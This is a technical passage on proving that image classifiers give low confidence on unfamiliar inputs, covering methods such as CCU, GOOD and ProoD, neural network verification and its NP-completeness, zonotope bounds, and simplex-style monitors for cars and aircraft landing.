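Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add one class for unfamiliar inputs instead of using a density model. They compute its logit from the squares of the last-layer features, with positive weights. The other logits grow at most linearly with the features, so the extra class's logit exceeds them once the features are large enough. Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class's confidence can tend to 1 as an input is scaled up. For ReLU networks, under a condition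 much like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction.

The theorem doesn't specify how far from the training data this happens. In the earlier two-class ReLU example, the logits were x and −x. If we add a third class with logit 0.1x² − 3, the confidence in the first class is 0.87 at x = 1, where the training data end. It rises to 0.996 at x = 5, then falls to 0.95 at x = 10 and 0.01 at x = 15. The network meets the guarantee but makes confident errors over a wide range outside its training data.

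Rashid and colleagues tested their network on noise images multiplied by 10,000. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted none of the noise images, while an ordinary network and one trained with Outlier Exposure accepted all of them. A network with an extra class but an ordinary logit accepted 20% on average over five training runs, and the margin of error suggests that it accepted all of them in one run and none in the other four. On six more realistic datasets, the squared logit made no clear difference. The acceptance rate was 6.0% with it and 5.7% with the ordinary extra class, compared with 11.7% for Outlier Exposure. Most of the good performance on realistic images therefore comes from training on outlier photographs, while the theorem explains the results on pixel values that no camera produces.

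(Rashid and colleagues also point out that the problem doesn't arise in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network for each input and so keeps the logits bounded. A bounded logit difference can still be large, so this doesn't ensure low confidence.)

### A bound for a ball from one number

CCU also gives a certificate for a ball around a chosen input x₀. If the ball has radius R, every point in it is at least d − R from a familiar bump whose centre is at distance d from x₀, and at most d′ + R from an outlier bump whose centre is at distance d′. Putting the shortest possible distances into the familiar density and the longest into the outlier density gives a single number b, which the ratio of the two can't exceed anywhere in the ball. Then

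confidence ≤ (1/K) × (1 + Kb/λ) / (1 + b/λ).

In the one-dimensional example, consider the ball from x = 4 to x = 6. Up to a shared constant factor, the familiar density there is at most exp(−4²/2) and the outlier density is at least ½ exp(−6²/8), so b = 2 exp(−3.5) = 0.060 and confidence is at most 0.151. The actual limit in this ball is 0.104, at x = 4. The bound is higher because it combines the familiar density at x = 4 with the outlier density at x = 6.

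Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise for each of five datasets. They found the largest ball around each image in which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1/K, where K is the number of classes (11% for ten classes). None of the balls contained a training or test image. Meinke and Hein then searched the balls for images on which other networks were confident. For an ordinary network and for Outlier Exposure, every ball contained an image with higher confidence than the median familiar image. For ACET, at most 3.5% of the balls did.

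This protection raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.6% for the ordinary network to 5.8%. However, CCU gave 5.3% of the familiar CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%, so a monitor that used the certificate's limit as its threshold would reject those too.

Unlike the per-pixel balls described above, CCU's balls use a distance that counts a change as small if familiar images often vary in that way, such as in overall brightness, and as large if they rarely do. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested CCU with per-pixel balls in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* and could certify nothing useful, even around noise. A likely reason is that a per-pixel ball allows many changes that familiar images almost never show, which makes the ball very large by CCU's measure.

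### Training with interval bounds

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), uses interval bounds during training to certify low confidence in per-pixel balls around real photographs. In each training step, it calculates upper bounds on the logit differences in the ball around each outlier image. It adds log(1 + a²/2) to the usual training loss, where a is the largest of these bounds. Unlike ACET, which lowers the highest confidence that a search finds, GOOD lowers an upper limit on the confidence for every image in the ball.

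CIFAR-10 contains no chimpanzees, and a network trained on it with Outlier Exposure had low confidence on a photograph of one. But the network had high confidence after a hardly visible change to the photograph, in which no pixel value changed by more than 0.01. The GOOD network's confidence is provably below 22.7% for every image that can be made by changing the photograph's pixel values by at most 0.01.

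Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise such results as a guaranteed AUROC. They replace the confidence for each unfamiliar image with its proven upper limit in the ball, keep the confidences for familiar images unchanged, and calculate the AUROC as usual. A network without any proof scores 0, so even values below 50% are somewhat informative. The table gives results, in percent, for datasets that GOOD didn't use in training.

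| Familiar data and radius | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, GOOD | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.4 | 98.7 | Clothes | 100.0 | 78.0 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.4 | 98.7 | Letters | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| House numbers, 0.03 | 95.5 | 96.3 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01, all outliers | 90.1 | 90.1 | CIFAR-100 | 70.0 | 54.2 |
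| CIFAR-10, 0.01, easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1 | 90.1 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 42.3 |

The guarantee is excellent for house numbers, which look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, but nearly worthless for letters, which look like digits. For letters, the strongest search lowered the AUROC to 53.8%, so the true worst case lies between the guaranteed 3.3% and 53.8%. GOOD still detects unaltered letters very well, with an average confidence of 27.1% on them compared with 91.5% for an ordinary network.

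The last two rows show a conflict between ordinary and guaranteed detection. The outlier collection contained some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence in a ball around a picture of a cat also lowers confidence on the cats in CIFAR-10, which is why the AUROC fell to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary network. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the interval bounds only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest bounds in each training step. For the rest, they trained the network to give low confidence only at the image itself.

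Low confidence on unfamiliar images is easier to certify than correct labels on familiar ones. Earlier classifiers trained with interval bounds to prove that small changes can't alter a familiar image's label reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a slightly smaller radius than GOOD's. GOOD applies its bounds only to unfamiliar images, so it can still use fine details to tell cats from dogs.

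Interval bounds restrict GOOD to fairly shallow networks, however. Its 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about five points below a standard network's. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### Moving the proof into a small detector

Meinke and colleagues removed this restriction by separating the two tasks. Their method, ProoD, uses any classifier together with a small network that estimates the probability p(i|x) that an image is familiar:

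p(k|x) = p(k|x, i) p(i|x) + (1/K)(1 − p(i|x))

The classifier's probability p(k|x, i) can't exceed 1, so

confidence ≤ 1/K + ((K − 1)/K) × (the largest value of p(i|x) in the ball).

The proof therefore only needs an upper limit on the detector's output and can ignore the classifier. If that output is at most 0.2 throughout a ball, confidence with ten classes is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, even if the classifier assigns probability 1 to a wrong class. This is like backing up a complex controller with a simple, verified one. The classifier handles ordinary unfamiliar images well because Meinke and colleagues train it with Outlier Exposure, and the detector limits confidence when a small change to an image makes the classifier overconfident.

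ProoD also has a guarantee of low confidence far from the data. The detector's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU units that feed it can't have negative outputs. As an input is scaled up in almost any direction, the outputs of these units grow, which drives the detector's output to 0 and the confidence to 1/K. The exceptions are directions in which none of the outputs grows. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions 100 times and found none.

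The detector has five layers and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for a GOOD network. On one graphics card, training took about 16 hours for the detector and four and a half for the classifier. Engineers can also attach a certified detector to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier, but the guarantee is somewhat weaker. For photographs of nine types of animal, with flowers as the unfamiliar data, this version had a guaranteed AUROC of 50.1%, compared with 57.5% when the classifier was trained to work with the detector.

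### A certified ranking is not a certified threshold

Meinke and colleagues also calculated how many unfamiliar images each network accepts at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data and a radius of 0.01, in percent. The last column is the proven upper limit on the share accepted if someone alters each image as unfavourably as possible within its ball. (They retrained GOOD with different outlier photographs, so its figures differ from those above.)

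| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Accepted, unaltered | Accepted, proven limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 90.0 | 0 | 56.3 | 100 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9 | 91.1 | 0 | 52.2 | 100 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 87.4 | 76.7 | 47.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 99.9 |
| ProoD's detector alone | – | 62.9 | 57.1 | 83.9 | 87.5 |

ProoD matches an ordinary network in accuracy and nearly matches GOOD's guaranteed AUROC. The bounds are also tight, since a search reduced the AUROC to 46.8%, only 0.7 points above the proven value. But at the threshold, the proven upper limit on the share of altered images accepted is 99.9%. The search got 99.7% accepted, so the limit is high because the network accepts almost all of these images, not because the bound is loose.

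The reason is that the guaranteed AUROC compares unfamiliar images with all familiar ones, including those with a confidence of 0.999, while the threshold must be low enough to accept familiar images with much lower confidence. The CIFAR-10 version of ProoD widens the gap by assuming that familiar images are about 20 times as common as outliers. If the detector's estimate before this assumption is 0.5, meaning an image is equally likely to be familiar or not, the assumption changes the odds from 1:1 to 20:1. This raises the detector's output to 0.95 and the limit on confidence to 0.96. To prove that confidence stays below 0.85, the estimate before the assumption has to be below 0.2 everywhere in the ball. Without the assumption, many familiar images would get low confidence as well.

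The detector alone, used as a separate monitor, gives the best guarantee by the measure in the last column. With animal photographs as the familiar data and cars as the unfamiliar data, it provably rejects at least 36% of the car images under any change within the ball, at a threshold that also rejects 5% of familiar images. This threshold is usable, but the guarantee is weak, and the detector provides no guarantee on artificial noise.

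### Networks that nobody trained for proof

Many networks in use were not trained to be certified, and interval bounds for them are usually too loose to prove anything useful. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) presents a tighter method for such networks. The method also covers networks that make random choices as they run, for example by switching off some units at random (dropout) and averaging the results.

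In the small network from the interval example, the last layer could reach a difference of 0.5 only by using values of h₁ and h₂ that need different values of x₁. Suppose h₁ and h₂ can still take any values in their intervals in the last layer, but a fixed multiple of each is subtracted from that layer's score. The first layer's score is the sum of the same multiples of the h₁ and h₂ it computes from the input. When the two layers use the same values of h₁ and h₂, the added and subtracted terms cancel. The sum of the two layers' separate maximum scores is therefore never below the true maximum, whatever multiples are used.

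With both prices at zero, this gives the interval bound again. Now set the price of h₂ to 1 and the price of h₁ to −1. The last layer's score is h₂ − h₁ minus a payment of h₂ − h₁, which is always zero. The first layer's score is h₂ − h₁ calculated from the actual inputs. Both units are on throughout this ball, so the score equals 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at most 0.3. The bound falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the exact answer. In a large network, a computer searches for good prices, and any prices it stops at give a valid bound. (Optimisers call these prices Lagrange multipliers. Berrada and colleagues extend them from numbers to functions in order to handle random layers.)

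For the largest dropout network tested, trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the guaranteed AUROC rose from 0% with standard bounds to 29.5%. A search for the worst case lowered the AUROC only to 67.4%, so the true worst-case value could be much higher than the guaranteed one. The calculation took about seven minutes for a typical image.

The balls in this experiment had a radius of 0.001. An ordinary camera records each pixel value in 256 levels, which are 0.0039 apart on this scale, so changing one pixel by one level moves the image outside the ball. The certificate therefore covers no image that such a camera could record except the one at the ball's center. The guarantee weakened quickly at larger radii. A small dropout network trained on digits had a guaranteed AUROC of 29.8% for letters at a radius of 0.01 and 3.1% at 0.05.

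Berrada and colleagues proved stronger guarantees by modelling the changes as random noise instead of the worst possible alteration. They assumed only that the noise stays within 0.04, averages zero and is seldom large, then bounded the network's average confidence. For a small digit classifier, this raised the guaranteed AUROC from 5.4% to 23.2%. Sensor noise is often closer to this description than to a deliberate attack, but the proof is valid only if the real noise meets these conditions.

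### What lies between the certified regions

In a ball of radius 0.01 around an image of CIFAR-10 size, each of the 3,072 pixel values can move up or down by as many as two levels. That gives up to five choices per value, or up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ images. These images all look the same to a person, but covering every possible image of this size would take at least 10⁵²⁵⁰ such balls.

The balls are also the wrong shape to cover the changes that happen on a road. Suppose an engineer certifies low confidence around one frame of the Indian test video that shows the decorative blue board. In the next frame, the car is slightly closer and the edge of a white letter has moved by one pixel. The pixel at that edge might go from 0.3 to 0.9, a change 60 times the radius. The certificate then doesn't cover the new frame, although the board, the light and the camera are the same.

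Larger balls don't solve this, because they soon include familiar images. A ball of radius 0.5 around a uniformly grey image contains every possible image, and a network with a certificate for it would never be confident about any image. A useful region would have to contain the decorative board from all distances and angles but leave out all real direction signs, which resemble it, and no ball in pixel space does both.

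Guarantees that hold only far from the training data don't cover the board either. A photograph of it has ordinary pixel values for a road scene, and the guarantee from Rashid and colleagues takes effect only at some unknown distance. CCU does give an explicit distance, but its Gaussian bumps are too crude to distinguish one kind of road photograph from another. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that CCU can't give meaningful guarantees around images that resemble the training data, and a photograph of an unknown object on a road is usually a near OOD input of this kind.

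These certificates are more useful against someone who makes small digital changes to a known outlier, or against slight sensor noise. They can also protect against a fault that produces extreme values, such as the blood test result without its decimal point, provided that the value is extreme enough. (The experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and newer methods may certify larger balls.)

In experiments, GOOD and ProoD produce nontrivial bounds around images from datasets they never used in training, which is encouraging. But each proof covers only one ball, so engineers still have to estimate by sampling how often the bound will be low around new unfamiliar images. By the rule of three, showing that the certificate fails for at most 1 in 10,000 images from a given source would still take about 30,000 independent successes, although engineers would learn more about each image than from an ordinary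 test.

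## Why verification does not yet reach all inputs

A proof that covers every image within a small distance of one photograph usually doesn't cover the next frame of the same video. Engineers would rather prove that a network gives low confidence on every unfamiliar input. Nobody can do this for camera images because of two problems: specification, which means writing the set of unfamiliar inputs as a formula, and computation, which means checking a large network against that formula.

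### Writing "unfamiliar" as a formula

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. In practice, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verifiers search for a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists. Here the property, confidence below the threshold, is easy to state, but the set of inputs is hard to specify.

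For some networks, the set of inputs to verify is easy to define. ACAS Xu is a group of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, and each takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The condition that the other aircraft is more than 15 kilometres away is a single inequality on the distance. But a camera image is a list of thousands of pixel values, and the condition that it shows a sign missing from the training set can't be written as an inequality on any of them.

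The usual research definition of out-of-distribution inputs doesn't help verification because it sets no boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes unfamiliar images as draws from a second probability distribution. In experiments, a dataset such as house numbers represents that distribution, and checking its images one by one tests the network on those images but doesn't verify its behavior on all unfamiliar inputs.

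Engineers can replace the missing formula with one they can write down. The simplest uses pixel distance and counts an image as unfamiliar if it lies further than r from every training image. Suppose a training image is a 32 × 32 greyscale picture of a sign, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adding a small bar to the symbol, which makes it a sign the network has never seen, might change 10 pixels from white to black, a distance of √10, or 3.2. Brightening the whole picture by 0.2 changes all 1,024 pixels, a distance of √(1,024 × 0.2²), or 6.4. The brighter picture of the same sign is therefore twice as far from the original as the new sign is, and no value of r classifies both correctly.

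A learned density model also gives a formula, so a verifier could try to prove that confidence is low wherever the modelled density is below some limit. But models trained on images of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on. A correct proof could therefore fail to cover the house numbers, because the model wouldn't place them in the low-density set.

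If engineers know the distribution of inputs, they can instead verify the probability that a network's output is safe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes a guaranteed range for this probability. The method suits a sensor whose noise engineers have measured, but not unknown objects on a road, because nobody has measured how often each kind will appear.

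Engineers already define the operational design domain (ODD) in terms of distances, angles and weather. A landing system's ODD might require a distance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, but the network receives pixels, not the distance. Translating the ODD into a set of images would require an exact model of how every runway looks from every permitted position in every permitted light. The ODD also contains unfamiliar inputs, such as the decorative board beside a road in daylight.

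Another option is to write a program that generates meaningful inputs, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) do in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Their guarantee is statistical, which Huang and colleagues describe as an alternative when a mathematical proof is hard to get. Like a simulator, the program generates only inputs that its author thought of.

With two-dimensional inputs, the specification problem almost disappears. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) examines a network whose inputs are points in a square, with each coordinate between −2 and 2. The familiar points form two clusters, and the unfamiliar ones are random points from the rest of the square. The method works backwards from the network's output to find an inner region where the network provably accepts every point and an outer region outside which the network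 provably rejects every point. The inner region covers about 90% of the accepted area and took 6.9 seconds to compute. The outer region is about 10% larger than the accepted area and took 2.9 seconds.

Anyone can plot those regions and see whether they fit the data, but for a small colour photograph the regions would have 3,072 dimensions. Even if a computer could calculate them, nobody could tell by looking whether they contained the decorative blue board.

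### On/off patterns and NP-completeness

Even if someone wrote the formula, checking a network on its whole input space would still be difficult. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) names two obstacles: the size of that space and the number of on/off patterns. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible values, so they can't be checked one at a time. A proof can treat many inputs together, but it then has to account for the on/off patterns.

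A ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of units on and off, so a computer can check one pattern quickly. Sun and colleagues give an example with two units, y₀ = max(0, x₁) and y₁ = max(0, x₀), where the task is to find the inputs that make y₀ larger than y₁. If both units are on, y₀ is larger when x₁ > x₀ > 0. If only y₀ is on, it is larger whenever x₁ > 0 and x₀ < 0. In the other two patterns, y₀ is never larger. Each added unit can double the number of patterns, so while two units have 4, 500 units can have about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

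Verifiers can often rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, but no known method does so quickly in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites the result and notes that it already holds for the logits, before softmax adds its own difficulties.

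A small construction shows why ReLU networks can be this hard. Take a puzzle with n switches, each 0 or 1, and R rules such as "a is on, or b is on, or c is off". A ReLU unit can express this rule as

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if the switches satisfy the rule and 0 if they break it. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction adds |a − ½| for each switch. Two ReLU units can compute this term, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all the terms can't exceed R + n/2, and it reaches that value only if some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below R + n/2 could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and these puzzles are a standard NP-complete problem.

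Given this result, nobody should expect a general verification method whose running time grows slowly with the size of the network. A particular sign reader may still be possible to verify, because trained networks aren't designed to be difficult cases.

Sun and colleagues change the network instead. They divide the units in each layer into groups and switch at most one whole group on and at most one off. Ten units in five groups then have 31 possible patterns instead of 1,024. They report only a slight loss of accuracy on handwritten digits. In a network with six layers of 50 units, grouping the units in pairs would reduce the maximum number of patterns from about 2 × 10⁹⁰ to about 8 × 10¹⁶, which is still far too many to check one by one.

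### Approximate bounds with zonotopes

Approximate verifiers avoid most of the patterns by accepting looser bounds. Many use zonotopes, sets of points that one can reach from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of several fixed directions. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

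max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

1. Write x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which lies between 0 and 2. It is never negative, so the first unit passes it on unchanged.
3. The difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, which lies between −1 and 1. The second unit can be on or off, so no linear expression describes it exactly. The method uses 0.5 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃ instead, where e₃ is a new variable from −1 to 1 that covers the error.
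4. Adding the two units gives 1.5 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃, which lies between 0 and 3.

The true range is 0 to 2, because the output is 2x₁ when x₁ is at least x₂ and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. A verifier trying to prove that the output never exceeds 2.6 would return "unknown" here, although the statement is true. A "safe" result would guarantee that the statement is true.

The example is looser than it has to be. Between −1 and 1, max(0, t) always lies between 0.5t and 0.5t + 0.5, so 0.25 + 0.25e₃ is enough to cover the error in step 3. The upper bound then falls to 2.5. (Plain interval bounds also give 3.)

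Splitting the input region tightens the bound further. Halving the range of each input gives four squares. In two of them x₁ − x₂ doesn't change sign, so the bounds are exact, and in the other two the upper bound is at most 2.25. With squares of side 0.1, the upper bound is 2.05, but this takes 100 squares. For a network with 561 inputs, halving each range once would create about 10¹⁶⁹ boxes, so a verifier has to choose carefully where to split.

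### Proofs that cover the whole input domain

Some verifiers prove a property for every input of a small network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) verifies confidence-based global robustness, which requires that if the network's confidence at an input x is above a threshold, every input within a distance ε of x gets the same class as x. Without the condition on confidence, no useful classifier could pass, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

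Their method joins two copies of the network, one for each input, and replaces softmax with straight-line pieces. The replacement makes an error that grows with the number of classes n. Apart from a small term for the straight-line pieces, it is at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)².

This error is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a confidence threshold, the method subtracts the error from it and verifies the lower value. The proof requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5. With ten classes, subtracting the error from any threshold below 1 gives a value below 0.5, so the method cannot certify it. Athavale and colleagues put the limit at two to five outputs.

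Athavale and colleagues tested networks with up to 50 units on tables of data about loans, incomes, law students and criminal defendants. Most proofs of robustness took less than a minute. For the loan network, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7, and they report that it is robust at all input distances for thresholds above 0.75. Taken literally, this result is of little use, because it can hold only if no input has confidence above 0.75. At a large enough distance all inputs are neighbours, and the counterexamples show that the network gives both answers, so any input above that confidence would have a neighbour with the other answer. They acknowledge the general risk that a network with low confidence everywhere passes automatically.

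The 2026 method improves on this in two ways. It avoids the softmax error by using the fact that confidence above a threshold τ requires the top logit to exceed every other by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 2.2 for τ = 0.9. It also tracks the difference between the two runs directly. In the zonotope example, each run would have its own error term, so even two runs on the same input could appear to differ by 1. The new method writes two neighbouring inputs as a large shared part and two small separate parts. For inputs from 0 to 1 that differ by at most 0.1, these are

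x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each run from −1 to 1. The shared part cancels in the difference, which never exceeds 0.1.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues also weakened the property so that a change of class is a failure only if both answers are confident. If a small change to the input moves the answer from dog with 95% confidence to cat with 60%, a system that rejects answers below 80% is still safe. The table shows their results for this version, with a limit of two hours per proof.

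| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Largest change per input | Lowest threshold proved | Time | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law students | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 s | None |
| Particle physics | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 58 s | Ran out of time at 0.6 and 0.7 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 6,914 s | None |
| Activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 11 s | None |
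| Activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 11 s | Ran out of time at 0.7 and 0.8, counterexample at 0.6 |

The earlier method handled at most 15 ReLU units, so this is rapid progress. On the three larger networks, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The activity network is the largest, but the tool verified it without splitting the input region, perhaps because the network's training favoured small weights. Errors accumulate through the six layers of ACAS Xu, which needed up to 168,798 splits.

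The ACAS Xu result is the weakest of the four. The proof covers only a small box of inputs, with two of the five input variables confined to intervals 0.05 wide. Athavale and colleagues found no input in that box with confidence above the threshold, so the network may have passed only because there were no confident inputs to test. They found confident inputs for the other three networks.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) describes a tool that searches for the smallest confidence level above which a given kind of change to the input never alters the predicted class. After three hours, the tool's upper and lower bounds on this level were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for an earlier tool.

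### Verified networks and networks in cars

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the organisers run every tool on the same kind of cloud hardware, with networks and properties in standard formats. Each task comes with its formula, so the competition measures progress on computation, not on the specification problem.

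ACAS Xu, with 300 ReLU units, is the competition's most complex fully connected network according to Athavale and colleagues. By comparison, ResNet-50, an image network that many object detectors build on, has 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 ReLU outputs in its first layer alone. That is about 1,600 times as many as in the whole activity network. It also takes 150,528 input values instead of 561. (The competition includes larger networks with other structures, but verifiers usually handle these only for small regions around given inputs.)

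A proof about a network's formula doesn't automatically apply to the program running in a car. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which computes with exact real numbers, from the deployed one, which rounds them. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, if you start with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different logits, and a proof with little margin may fail on one of them.

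### Stable answers can still be confident errors

Even if the 2026 method worked on ResNet-50, it wouldn't show that unfamiliar inputs get low confidence. Global robustness requires that confident answers don't change abruptly, so a network that labelled every possible image "direction" with 99% confidence would satisfy it.

Athavale and colleagues compare the two versions of their property using a less extreme classifier, with one input x and two logits, x and 0. Its confidence is above 0.75 when x is above 1.1 or below −1.1. Two confident inputs with different answers are therefore at least 2.2 apart, so no change of 1.5 or less can turn one into the other, and the classifier passes the weaker version. But its confidence keeps rising outside the training data. If the data lie between −2 and 2, its confidence is 0.88 at the edge of the data and 0.99995 at x = 10.

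The proof shows that any two regions where the network confidently gives different answers are separated by a gap more than ε wide, in which its confidence is low. In the example, this gap lies around x = 0, between the classes. But unfamiliar inputs can lie anywhere, and the proof does not guarantee low confidence outside such gaps.

Global robustness avoids the specification problem because it treats all inputs alike. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines the input space as a box with lower and upper limits for each input variable. A box that contains every possible image also contains the familiar ones, so requiring low confidence throughout the box would produce a network that never gives a confident output, even on familiar images.

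Proving low confidence is in one respect easier than proving global robustness, because it involves one run of the network instead of two. For the activity network, a set of inputs such as "every motion sensor at its maximum" is simple to define, and current tools could probably check it. Such a proof would be useful for a sensor fault that engineers have listed, but it wouldn't cover an unfamiliar way of walking.

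### Verifying the monitor instead

Engineers could follow the simplex design, leaving the vision network unverified and proving instead that the monitor and the fallback work. Much of this is feasible today because a position monitor for a landing system is a short list of inequalities and a braking controller has only a few inputs. Engineers can prove that a car starts to brake within half a second of a rejection by the monitor and that it then stops in time.

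These proofs cover only the fallback, which takes over after the monitor rejects an input. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues built for runway detection rejected 40.8% of images and accepted a wrong result from the detector on another 10.5%. If the fallback failed after 1% of rejections, it would add failures on 0.4% of images, for a total of 10.9%. Proving that the fallback never fails would lower that total only to 10.5%.

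Engineers can also prove facts about a monitor such as Outside-the-Box. If it checks the last layer, every image it accepts, familiar or not, has last-layer values within the recorded ranges, so the logits are bounded. But this doesn't help when an unfamiliar image produces values within those ranges, as the dogs did in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

Making the monitor a small neural network doesn't avoid the specification problem. The monitor could be easier to verify than the main network, but someone would still have to write a property that specifies which images it should reject.

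The approach works much better when the monitor doesn't have to recognise the image. A radar can measure the distance to an obstacle without identifying it. If the car brakes whenever that distance falls below its stopping distance, the proof holds for every image the camera could produce, because it doesn't depend on the image. It does depend on the radar detecting the obstacle, and engineers need other evidence that it will. Radar can't read speed limit signs, but a car could let the network lower the speed limit set by the map and never raise it. A confident error then couldn't make the car exceed the map's limit, though it could make the car slow to 30 on a motorway.

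For landing, an independent position measurement allows a similar proof. Suppose satellite navigation is accurate to within 10 metres, and the system rejects the network's position whenever the two differ by more than 15 metres. An accepted position can then be wrong by at most 10 + 15 = 25 metres, whatever the camera image shows. This may be accurate enough several kilometres from the runway, but not at touchdown, because a runway 45 metres wide extends only 22.5 metres to each side of its centre line.
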